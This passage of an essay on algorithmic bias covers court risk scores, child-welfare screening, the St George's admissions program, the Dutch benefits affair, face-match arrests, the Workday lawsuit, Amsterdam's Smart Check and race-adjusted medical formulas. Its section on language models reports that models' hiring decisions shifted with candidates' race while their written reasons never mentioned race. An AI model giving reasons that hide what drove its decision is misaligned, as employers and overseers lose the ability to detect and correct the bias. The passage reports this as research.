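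A score can also change how judges see a defendant's circumstances. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about an invented defendant who was either affluent or relatively poor. Without a risk score, the probability of a prison sentence was 59.5% for the affluent defendant and 45.8% for the poor one. With a score, the probabilities were 44.4% and 61.2%. The experiment varied class rather than race, but it clearly shows the same information helping one group and harming another. Perhaps judges saw poverty as a reason for leniency until they were given a score, and then saw it as a sign of danger.

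### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, users of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool seem to have reduced a disparity in its advice. Since 2016, the tool has given workers who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect a score from 1 to 20. It uses county records to estimate the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. A worker then decides whether the county should investigate. The tool has more information about poor families, because they use more public services, than about families who pay for private treatment or counselling.

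*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues, compared the workers' decisions with those the county would have made by following the tool's scores alone. Those scores would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose families the county investigated. The workers' decisions produced a gap of 9 points. In interviews, workers said they considered the family's whole situation and made allowances for factors the tool could not take into account.

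Katherine Rittenhouse, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan viewed the tool more favourably in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. They compared decisions before and after its introduction and found that racial disparities had narrowed. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool, so an independent replication would be useful, but their involvement does not justify dismissing the result.

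The studies made different comparisons, which is why they seem to disagree about whether the tool or the workers narrowed the gap. Suppose the gap had been 12 points before the county introduced the tool. Following the scores blindly would then have widened it to 20, while workers who used the scores as one source of information narrowed it to 9. The scores alone would produce a wider gap than the workers using them, but the county would still be fairer with the tool than without it. Only the comparison over time can show whether the county should keep the tool, while the comparison with the scores alone shows what might happen if the county took away the workers' discretion.

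For a time, a technical fault caused the system to miscalculate some of the scores it displayed. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that the Allegheny workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. The participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment behaved very differently. The Allegheny workers had grounds for disagreeing with the tool because they had experience, a caller's account and access to the family's records, whereas someone with four minutes to choose between equally good résumés has almost no grounds for doing so.

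## Official inquiries and lawsuits

Inquiries and courts can trace a tool's output to the person it harmed because they can demand internal documents and question staff. Error rates alone don't show whether anyone lost a job or spent a night in a cell. But inquiries and lawsuits usually start with a complaint or a chance discovery, so they are a poor guide to how common such harm is.

### St George's medical school

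In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London received about 2,000 applications a year. It interviewed roughly a quarter of the applicants and made offers to about 70% of those, so most rejections came at the first screening, before the interview. The vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, had begun writing a program in the 1970s to take over this screening. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he mainly wanted to save time but also hoped to remove inconsistencies between staff.

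Franglen studied how he and his colleagues graded applications, then adjusted the program until its results matched theirs 90% to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all of the initial selection. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes the school's old admission files as training data. The analogy is fair, although Franglen worked out the rules himself instead of using a learning algorithm.

The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Joe Collier, then a senior lecturer, recalls in *A racist episode* (2020) that in November 1986 he happened to pass an office where an administrator, William Evans, was using the program. Collier asked him to enter the applicant on the screen as a white man, and the score was 19, for which the school would have offered an interview. When Evans entered the same applicant as a non-white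 woman, the score rose to 37 and the school would have rejected her.

Collier had run a paired test by hand. The 18-point difference fits the later findings of the Commission for Racial Equality, then Britain's official body against racial discrimination. The Commission found that the program imposed a penalty of 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three points for being a woman.

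Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the commission, which published its findings on 25 February 1988. The school accepted that the allegations were proven, according to the parliamentary record in Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988). Lowry and Macpherson's *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, estimated that up to 60 people a year may have lost an interview because of their sex or race. If 70% of them would have received offers, like other interviewees, they lost up to about 42 offers a year at a school with 150 places. The school later offered places to three people it had rejected.

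Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program only reproduced existing bias and added none of its own. Franglen had set out to copy the selectors, which is good evidence that the program reflected their bias, but the evidence that it added none is weaker. If the program disagreed with the staff about 5% to 10% of applicants, those disagreements would affect 100 to 200 people a year, enough to include all 60. Ruling out added bias would require checking whether the disagreements mostly harmed women and minorities.

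People at the school knew about the problem years before Collier did. A senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. In 1984 Evans raised concerns about discrimination, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential in case Collier heard of it. The commission criticised staff who did not know what the program contained, many of whom regarded it as unquestionable. Both the program's apparent neutrality and ordinary secrecy helped to hide the bias. But when the commission examined the program, it found a written rule that stated the penalty in points, which it could never have got from the selectors.

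The inquiry could not show whether St George's was unusual. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, so St George's may have been fairer than some other schools despite its proven bias. A national study, *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* (1995), followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. After adjustment for education and some other factors, applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which is consistent with selectors reacting to names on a form. The Independent reported that researchers found a significant disadvantage for non-European surnames at 12 of the 28 schools, and that discrimination had declined since 1986.

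The commission recommended adding a question about race to the application form, because nobody can tell whether a school rejects too many minority applicants without knowing how many applied. Developers who delete race from their data cannot test for bias for the same reason.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. From 2013 it used a model to give applications a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials were not told why a score was high.

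The model used whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen as an input. Citizenship had some relevance because foreign parents qualify only if they live in the country legally, but the tax authority could have checked legal residence directly. Using citizenship instead made officials more likely to investigate foreign parents whose right to the allowance was not in doubt.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in July 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the tax authority had used nationality in searches for organised fraud, and had kept records of about 1.4 million people's second nationality years after it should have deleted them. In December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

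A high score led only to a check, and the worst harm came from what officials did afterwards. If they found an error, they often stopped the allowance and demanded back everything they had paid for the year. A parent who had received €12,000 but could not prove they had paid their €400 share of the fees might owe the full €12,000. Officials also refused payment plans to parents they accused of intent or gross negligence. Families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. More than a thousand children from affected families went into care, though nobody has established how many of these removals the debts caused.

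In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary committee concluded in its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts, which for years had upheld orders for parents to repay their entire childcare allowance. The government resigned in January 2021, and the state has since recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims.

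That total includes many families whom the model did not select, although people sometimes cite it as the number harmed by an algorithm. In some investigations, officials suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped the allowances of all its customers. In a separate 2022 decision, the Data Protection Authority found that tax staff who kept a fraud blacklist had instructions to judge risk partly by people's nationality and appearance. The same organisation therefore had both biased software and biased officials, and the count of victims does not separate their effects. Removing nationality from the model would have made the checks fairer, but a parent who made a trivial mistake would still have had to repay the whole allowance.

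### Arrests after a face match

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. They were investigating the 2018 theft of watches from a shop. A face search had matched a still from the shop's security video to an old driving-licence photograph of Williams. Police put the photograph in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who picked Williams. She had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft.

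The line-up adds little evidence beyond the software's match. The software selected Williams because his face resembled the one in the video. Someone who then compares several photographs with the same video will tend to pick the face that looks most similar, which is likely to be that of the person the software selected.

A false face match can also mislead a witness who saw the crime. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman, for carjacking after facial recognition software flagged her as a match and the robbery victim then picked her from a line-up. She was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the robber as pregnant.

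Police often had evidence that could have cleared the suspect. In January 2025, The Washington Post reviewed eight wrongful arrests and found that officers could probably have ruled out most of the suspects through basic police work, such as checking alibis or comparing tattoos. Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in New Jersey in 2019 over an incident about 30 miles from where he was at the time.

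The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine wrongful arrests following face searches by March 2026. The true number may be higher, because police do not always disclose that a face search led them to a suspect. Most of the arrested people who have been publicly named are Black. Higher false match rates for Black faces would produce this pattern, but so would police running more searches for Black suspects, and nine cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

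In 2024 Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that its officers would not arrest anyone based only on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. The rule makes a false match less likely to end in an arrest, but it does not make the software more accurate.

In a well-known case from February 2024, police cameras in London wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black man who worked to prevent knife crime, to someone on a watchlist. Officers did not arrest him, but they held him for at least 20 minutes, asked for his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest. They did this even though he had shown them identification, which was better evidence than the match. Zuiderveen Borgesius uses the term "automation bias" for the tendency to believe a computer or follow its advice, and adds that people may also follow it to reduce their own responsibility.

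### Ewert v. Canada

A court can also rule against the use of a tool without finding that the tool is biased. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five tools that Canada's prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. The results could affect a prisoner's security level and chance of parole. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and Ewert argued that nobody had shown they were valid for Indigenous prisoners.

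In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Ewert, a prisoner, by seven votes to two. Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". The service had known of doubts about its assessment tools since 2000 but kept using them without doing the research needed to resolve those doubts. The court declared that the service had broken its legal duty.

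The court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims partly because he had not proved that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk. He could hardly have proved it, since a prisoner has no access to the scores and later records of thousands of others. The ruling is useful because it makes the institution that holds the data responsible for checking the tools. But this duty comes from a law about prisons, so it does not apply to landlords or employers.

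### The case against Workday

Workday sells software that many large American employers use to handle job applications. The lawsuit against the company has produced many rulings since 2023, but none on whether Workday's tools discriminate.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and got none. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Dayton's BIN 1340, reports the plaintiffs' claim that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past bias. The plaintiffs also say Morehouse College, a historically Black college on Mobley's résumé, could have indicated his race. Some rejections came within hours, which they take as a sign of automated screening. Workday disputes the claim about training and says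 that its tools assess qualifications and that employers control who gets rejected.

A hundred rejections are hard to interpret as evidence. According to the plaintiffs, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had the same chance of an offer, independent of the others, about one in 2,700 people who applied for 100 jobs would be rejected every time. But the chances are neither equal nor independent, and people who apply for 100 jobs are mostly people who keep being turned down.

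#### Rulings on who is responsible

Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed the disparate impact claims to continue. She ruled that Workday was not an employment agency but could be liable as an agent of the employers. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she reasoned that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

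Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* that this liability covers what Workday's own AI does but not screening by criteria that an employer chose. If an employer set the software to reject everyone without a degree, for example, the employer would probably be responsible for any resulting disparity.

On 22 June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law go ahead, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood point out in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that this could expose such companies to claims from applicants who live in other states. In the same order Lin dismissed a race claim by an Asian American plaintiff, but only because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it.

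The age claim has advanced furthest. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have joined. People Matters reported that when Workday warned that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, Lin replied that this was because the company was plausibly accused of "discriminating against a broad swath of applicants". In July 2026 Workday failed to get permission for an early appeal on whether federal age discrimination law protects applicants in this way, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

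#### Missing evidence

The plaintiffs have struggled to get the data they need. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold the data from its own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected these data because the company's lawyers had curated them and used the results. The court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, which belong to the employers. Without such data, the plaintiffs cannot calculate whether the tools would fail the four-fifths rule.

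In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argued that the classes would include millions of people who had applied to hundreds of employers. It also argued that two companies had built the three disputed features, and that each employer switches them on and configures them for itself. If so, one plaintiff's experience may reveal little about another's, much as the pymetrics results varied between positions.

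Workday also argued that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly report rejections from both kinds of employer, whether or not the software is biased. Comparing rejection rates by race, with and without the features, would be much more informative. The court will hear the arguments about the classes on 9 March 2027.

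### The law in December 2026

Mobley's case depends on disparate impact, as Mary Louis's case against SafeRent did. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported that Executive Order 14281, which President Donald Trump signed on 23 April 2025, directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to stop using this theory to enforce civil rights law. The EEOC had supported Mobley in court, citing guidance on AI in hiring that the agency later deleted.

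Job applicants can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. However, they must now sue without federal investigators to gather evidence for them. The change in policy affects police forces and other bodies that receive Justice Department money more. In December 2025 the department repealed its rules against disparate impact in the programmes it funds. Only the government could have enforced those rules, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue under such rules.

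The European Union's AI Act classes many tools for recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and policing as high-risk. Their developers must examine training data for possible biases, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

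Until then, Europeans must rely mainly on discrimination law and data protection law, which Zuiderveen Borgesius considers the most relevant legal tools against biased AI. The Dutch authority used data protection law to fine the tax office. But most discrimination statutes cover only listed characteristics, such as skin colour. A tool that sorts people into new categories unrelated to these characteristics could treat some people unfairly without violating such a statute.

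## Attempts to remove the bias and what they reveal about its cause

Trying to remove a bias can also show what caused it. If a developer changes only the training data and a disparity disappears, the disparity came from the data. If it remains, the cause is probably what the tool predicts, where people use it or the society around it. In the hospital tool that predicted costs, changing the label it was trained to predict removed most of the racial gap in the scores, which indicates that the choice of label was the main cause.

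Removing a bias helps identify its cause only if the repair changes a suspected cause. A separate cut-off for each race, or a fairness constraint like those in the COMPAS experiments, can equalise a chosen rate regardless of why the groups differed. A repair can also work on old records but fail on new ones, as happened in Amsterdam.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

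Amsterdam knew about earlier Dutch scandals and took unusual care, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It chose a model whose predictions people can trace back to its 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. It left out gender, nationality, age and likely proxies such as postcodes. The city consulted its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, and later let journalists test the model.

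It also had to choose a definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by an investigative newsroom, gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
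| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Judged by the last measure, the model put Dutch applicants at a disadvantage.

In 2022 the city tested the model on past applications, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found the opposite bias, against Dutch nationals and women.

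The training data may explain why the model reversed the caseworkers' bias. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, so it learned only from people officials had already chosen to investigate. Rambachan and Roth showed that bias can reverse in such data. If caseworkers referred Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, the model would have learned to rate Dutch applicants as lower risk. Lighthouse Reports' figures are consistent with this, since they imply that 47% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch ones warranted investigation. But nobody has tested this explanation, and non-Dutch applicants may simply have made more mistakes on the forms. The city also admitted that its labels were partly a matter of interpretation.

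#### Reweighting the data

The city tried to remove the bias by giving some training cases more weight than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 45 of them labelled as worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled that way. To give both groups the overall rate of 52.5%, the developer counts each of the 60 as 0.875 of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants as about 1.19. The weights for Western applicants are adjusted in the opposite direction. Nationality then no longer predicts the label, which makes inputs that reveal nationality less useful to the model.

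In tests before the pilot, this almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, which is good evidence that the gap came from the training data. But the groups now differed more in the share of flags that were wrong. The model had already wrongly flagged parents more often, and it became more unfair to them. The city had not checked for bias against parents. Its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, claimed that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

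#### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model.

| | Whom it wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals; women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch applicants (by 30%); men (by 14%) |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Little difference by nationality; men still more often |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch nationals; women (by 22%) |

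The model also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The cut-off was probably part of the problem, since more than half of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags but might not have removed the new bias.

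The cause of that bias is unclear. The new applicants may have differed from the old ones, or the investigators may have judged them differently. The bias could also have been partly due to chance. If the pilot had covered 800 women and 800 men and wrongly flagged about 12% of the women and 10% of the men, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The pilot shows that the earlier test did not predict how the model would behave, but it does not show that reweighting cannot work.

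Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte. The city then went back to using caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected.

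### Taking race out of medical formulas

Smart Check never received an applicant's nationality, but many medical formulas used race openly. For decades, doctors gave Black and white patients different scores for identical test results, according to WFSU News' *Race-adjusted medical test scores harm Black patients* (2026). The health policy organisation KFF reports in its brief *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from such tools.

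The best-documented change is to eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood. Doctors calculate it from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The old formulas raised the result for Black patients by about 16% to 21% (Oza, 2026, *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*). The formulas' developers had found that Black people in their studies had more creatinine, on average, at the same level of kidney function.

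American patients can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant when their eGFR falls to 20. A Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 18 got a 21 or 22 and had to become sicker to qualify. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reported that the calculation had delayed Black patients' transplants for years.

American medicine phased out the old equation in 2022. The change corrected only future scores, so patients already on the list also needed credit for the waiting time they had lost. The national transplant network made hospitals give Black candidates that credit. Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the effects in March 2026. According to the medical reference service epocrates, more than 21,000 candidates gained waiting time between January 2023 and June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per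 1,000 listings among Black candidates. Because kidneys are scarce, moving some people up the list moves others down, but the old order had put Black patients too low.

The new formula still makes errors that differ by race. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed it, reported in 2021 that the old formula overestimated Black patients' kidney function by a median of 3.7 units, while the new one underestimated it by 3.6 and overestimated everyone else's by 3.9. A version that also uses cystatin C, another substance in the blood, was more accurate and had a smaller racial gap. Deleting race removed a harmful adjustment, but measuring cystatin C as well did more to make the estimates equally accurate.

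Lung tests compare how much air a patient can blow out with the amount expected from a healthy person, and many formulas used a lower expected amount for Black people. Suppose the expected volume is 4.0 litres for a white man and 3.4 litres for a Black man of the same age and height. If both blow out 3.1 litres, the white man scores 78% and the Black man 91%. A doctor who treats anything below 80% as a warning sign would investigate only the white man.

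The American Thoracic Society has urged doctors to replace race-based lung tests, and the American Heart Association has removed race from a common calculator of heart disease risk, WHYY reported. Removing race does not help everyone. A lower lung score can help a Black patient get treatment or disability benefits, but it can also disqualify that patient from a job that requires healthy lungs or make a surgeon less willing to operate.

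Officials can also adjust for race when they rate hospitals or clinics. In July 2025 American officials stopped collecting some of the information on race and ethnicity that Medicare had used to calculate death rates at dialysis centres. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations could have big* (2026) reports that thousands of centres could appear to perform better or worse as a result. Suppose the old formula predicted 20 deaths per 100 patients in one group and 15 in another. A centre that treats only the second group and has 16 deaths per 100 would look slightly worse than expected. If the new formula predicts 18 deaths per 100 for everyone, the same centre would look better than expected without having changed its care, which could mislead patients choosing a centre.

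### When an X-ray model moves to another hospital

Amsterdam's correction failed on new applicants in the same city. The change is bigger when a hospital buys a medical imaging model trained elsewhere. For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. The models had picked up signs of patients' race, sex and age from the images, and those that encoded more of this information tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often disease was missed. Several training methods closed the gaps in the Boston data with little loss of overall accuracy.

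The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from elsewhere in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They examined 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic. In five of these, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in Boston was weakly related to fairness elsewhere.

Suppose a model's scores are five points too low for Black patients at one hospital because they are more often X-rayed with a portable machine. The developer corrects this by adding five points to Black patients' scores. At another hospital that uses the same machine for everyone, there is no error to correct, so the added points create a bias in the opposite direction.

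Yang and colleagues found that the models from which a patient's group was hardest to infer were, on average, fairer in new hospitals than the models with the smallest gaps between groups in Boston. Removing the information a shortcut depends on is more likely to help in a new setting than adding a correction calculated for the old one. But removing that information is not always desirable, since sex, for instance, affects the risk of some diseases.

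In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) instead added artificial images of under-represented groups to the training data. As the title indicates, this improved fairness even when conditions changed, so corrections made through the data can still work in a new hospital.

More recent work suggests that part of the problem is the cut-off score above which a model reports a finding. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that models usually still detected disease at other institutions but raised more false alarms. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) compared 117 chest X-ray models within each of two hospitals. They found no significant racial difference in how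 well the models ranked patients with a finding above those without one, but false positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. In the median model, the gap was 12 false positives per 100 healthy images at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

A model can rank patients equally well within two groups but give one group consistently higher scores. A single cut-off then produces more false alarms in that group and usually detects more of its disease cases. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the cut-off for each group before retraining a model. They did not test whether changing the cut-off would solve the problem, and one that works in one hospital may be wrong for another.

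They also pretrained models on equal numbers of images from each racial category, and the pattern remained. This is evidence that unequal numbers in pretraining were not the main cause. It is weaker evidence against training data in general as the cause, because the final training step still used the ordinary mix of patients. The finding of equal ranking is also uncertain, because the test at the first hospital could have missed fairly large differences.

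### Editing how a language model represents race

Users can try to remove a language model's bias by simply telling it not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions. They failed once the hiring requests included realistic details such as the company's name and a description of its culture. One model's gap in interview rates grew from 2 percentage points in a simple test to 11 with these details, in favour of Black candidates.

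Other details changed the result unpredictably. When the researchers added information about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the researchers asked for reasons before a decision, then returned when they told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing Meta's language about diversity, a plausible cause, made little difference. The models' written reasons never mentioned race, even for résumés on which changing the candidate's race or sex changed the decision, so an employer who read them would have missed the bias.

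Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' internal calculations. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. They compared the average numbers for texts about Black people with those for texts about white people, and used the difference to find a "direction" associated with race. If **v** is the model's current list of numbers, **u** is that direction (with length 1) and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages, the edited list is:

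**v′** = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**

**v** · **u** measures how far the list **v** points in the race direction **u**. If this value averages 4 for Black people and 2 for white people, the edit sets it to 3 for everyone and leaves the rest of the list unchanged. The researchers made the same kind of edit for gender, and applied both edits throughout the model every time it read a résumé.

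The edit reduced the gap to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. It also worked when the only sign of race was membership of a college alumni network, even though the researchers had found the race direction using a separate set of invented cases. Because the résumés and instructions stayed the same, this is good evidence that the gap depended on the model's internal representation of race. The result doesn't show whether that representation began to affect hiring during the first stage of training or during post-training.

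The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. The edit also requires access to a model's internals, so an employer who rents a commercial model cannot do it without the developer's help. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and white candidates and did not test dialect, where other researchers found the most persistent bias against Black people.

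### Equally accurate models with different disparities

Developers may be able to reduce a disparity without changing the data or editing a model, simply by training several models and comparing them. Training often begins with random numbers, and developers make many small choices, such as which inputs to keep. Two models can therefore be equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. Suppose a lender tests two models on 500 white and 500 Black applicants, half of whom in each group would repay:

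| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 800 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
| White applicants approved | 300 | 260 |
| Black applicants approved | 200 | 240 |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.92 |

If two models were equally accurate but one produced a larger racial disparity, a lender that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either. If it picked the less fair one, the extra disparity would come from its failure to look for a better model, since the data allowed one.

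Under American law, someone who claims disparate impact can win by identifying another method that serves the firm's goals equally well with less disparity, as *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains. But a rejected applicant rarely has the data to train an alternative model. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), by Emily Black and colleagues, therefore argues that firms should have to search for less discriminatory alternatives before they use a model for jobs, housing or credit, and to show in court that their search was reasonable.

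It is sensible to make the firm search for a less biased model, because it has the data and can easily compare many models. Still, the model with the smallest gap in a test may have done well partly by chance, and the gap may grow when new people apply. Pymetrics adjusted its models before using them and still had large disparities in some positions. A search also leaves unchanged what the models are trained to predict. If the hospital tool's vendor had compared a thousand models that all predicted cost, it might never have found one that predicted illness well.

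Another difficulty, raised in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), is that when equally accurate models disagree about someone, whether that person is rejected depends on which model the firm happened to choose. Choosing the model with less disparity may be fairer to the group, but some people will still lose a loan or job that another equally accurate model would have given them. The paper examines what Canadian anti-discrimination law could do about this in employment.

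### Who should decide on the remedy

People who worked on Smart Check disagree about whether the city should have kept trying. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, pointed out that ending the pilot was also a decision to return to biased caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than humans, when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers.

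The best argument for measuring and correcting bias is that doing so has already helped people. Measuring the hospital tool's errors led to a better label, and correcting the kidney formula restored waiting time to thousands of patients. Even Smart Check's failure produced evidence about the caseworkers that the city might not otherwise have collected. Abandoning a tool whenever a test finds bias could leave people with a worse process that nobody tests. On this view, Amsterdam should have raised the cut-off and continued testing without letting the results affect applicants.

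Measuring bias cannot determine whether a city should score welfare applicants at all. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member body that included benefit recipients and their advocates, objected to Smart Check in March 2022, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, a tool that caught 80% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would flag 24 fraudulent applications and 97 honest ones in every 1,000. Equalising the errors between groups would spread those 97 needless investigations more evenly but would not make them less stressful. Smart Check also looked for mistakes, so more of its flags could have been useful, but an honest mistake is a weaker reason than fraud to search someone's bank records.

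Gentelet and Mathieu study the conditions under which digital projects respect and support the communities where people use them. This requires asking the community what it needs before choosing what to build. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. It could use much of the same technology, but its mistakes would be far less likely to harm anyone.

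The strongest reason to give affected people a say is that they are the ones harmed by errors and may notice problems that developers have not thought to measure. The council persuaded Amsterdam to use fewer inputs and leave out age, but when it objected to the pilot, it could not stop the city from going ahead.

A veto would have its own risks. Fifteen people may not represent about 35,000 welfare recipients, and they could block a tool that would have treated applicants better than caseworkers do. De Koning thought the council would never have accepted Smart Check, whatever the tests showed. Consultation also can't measure a tool's error rate, so a community would still need evidence like Amsterdam's to decide whether to accept one.

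Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, agreed that the existing process was discriminatory and added that the council had always said so. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
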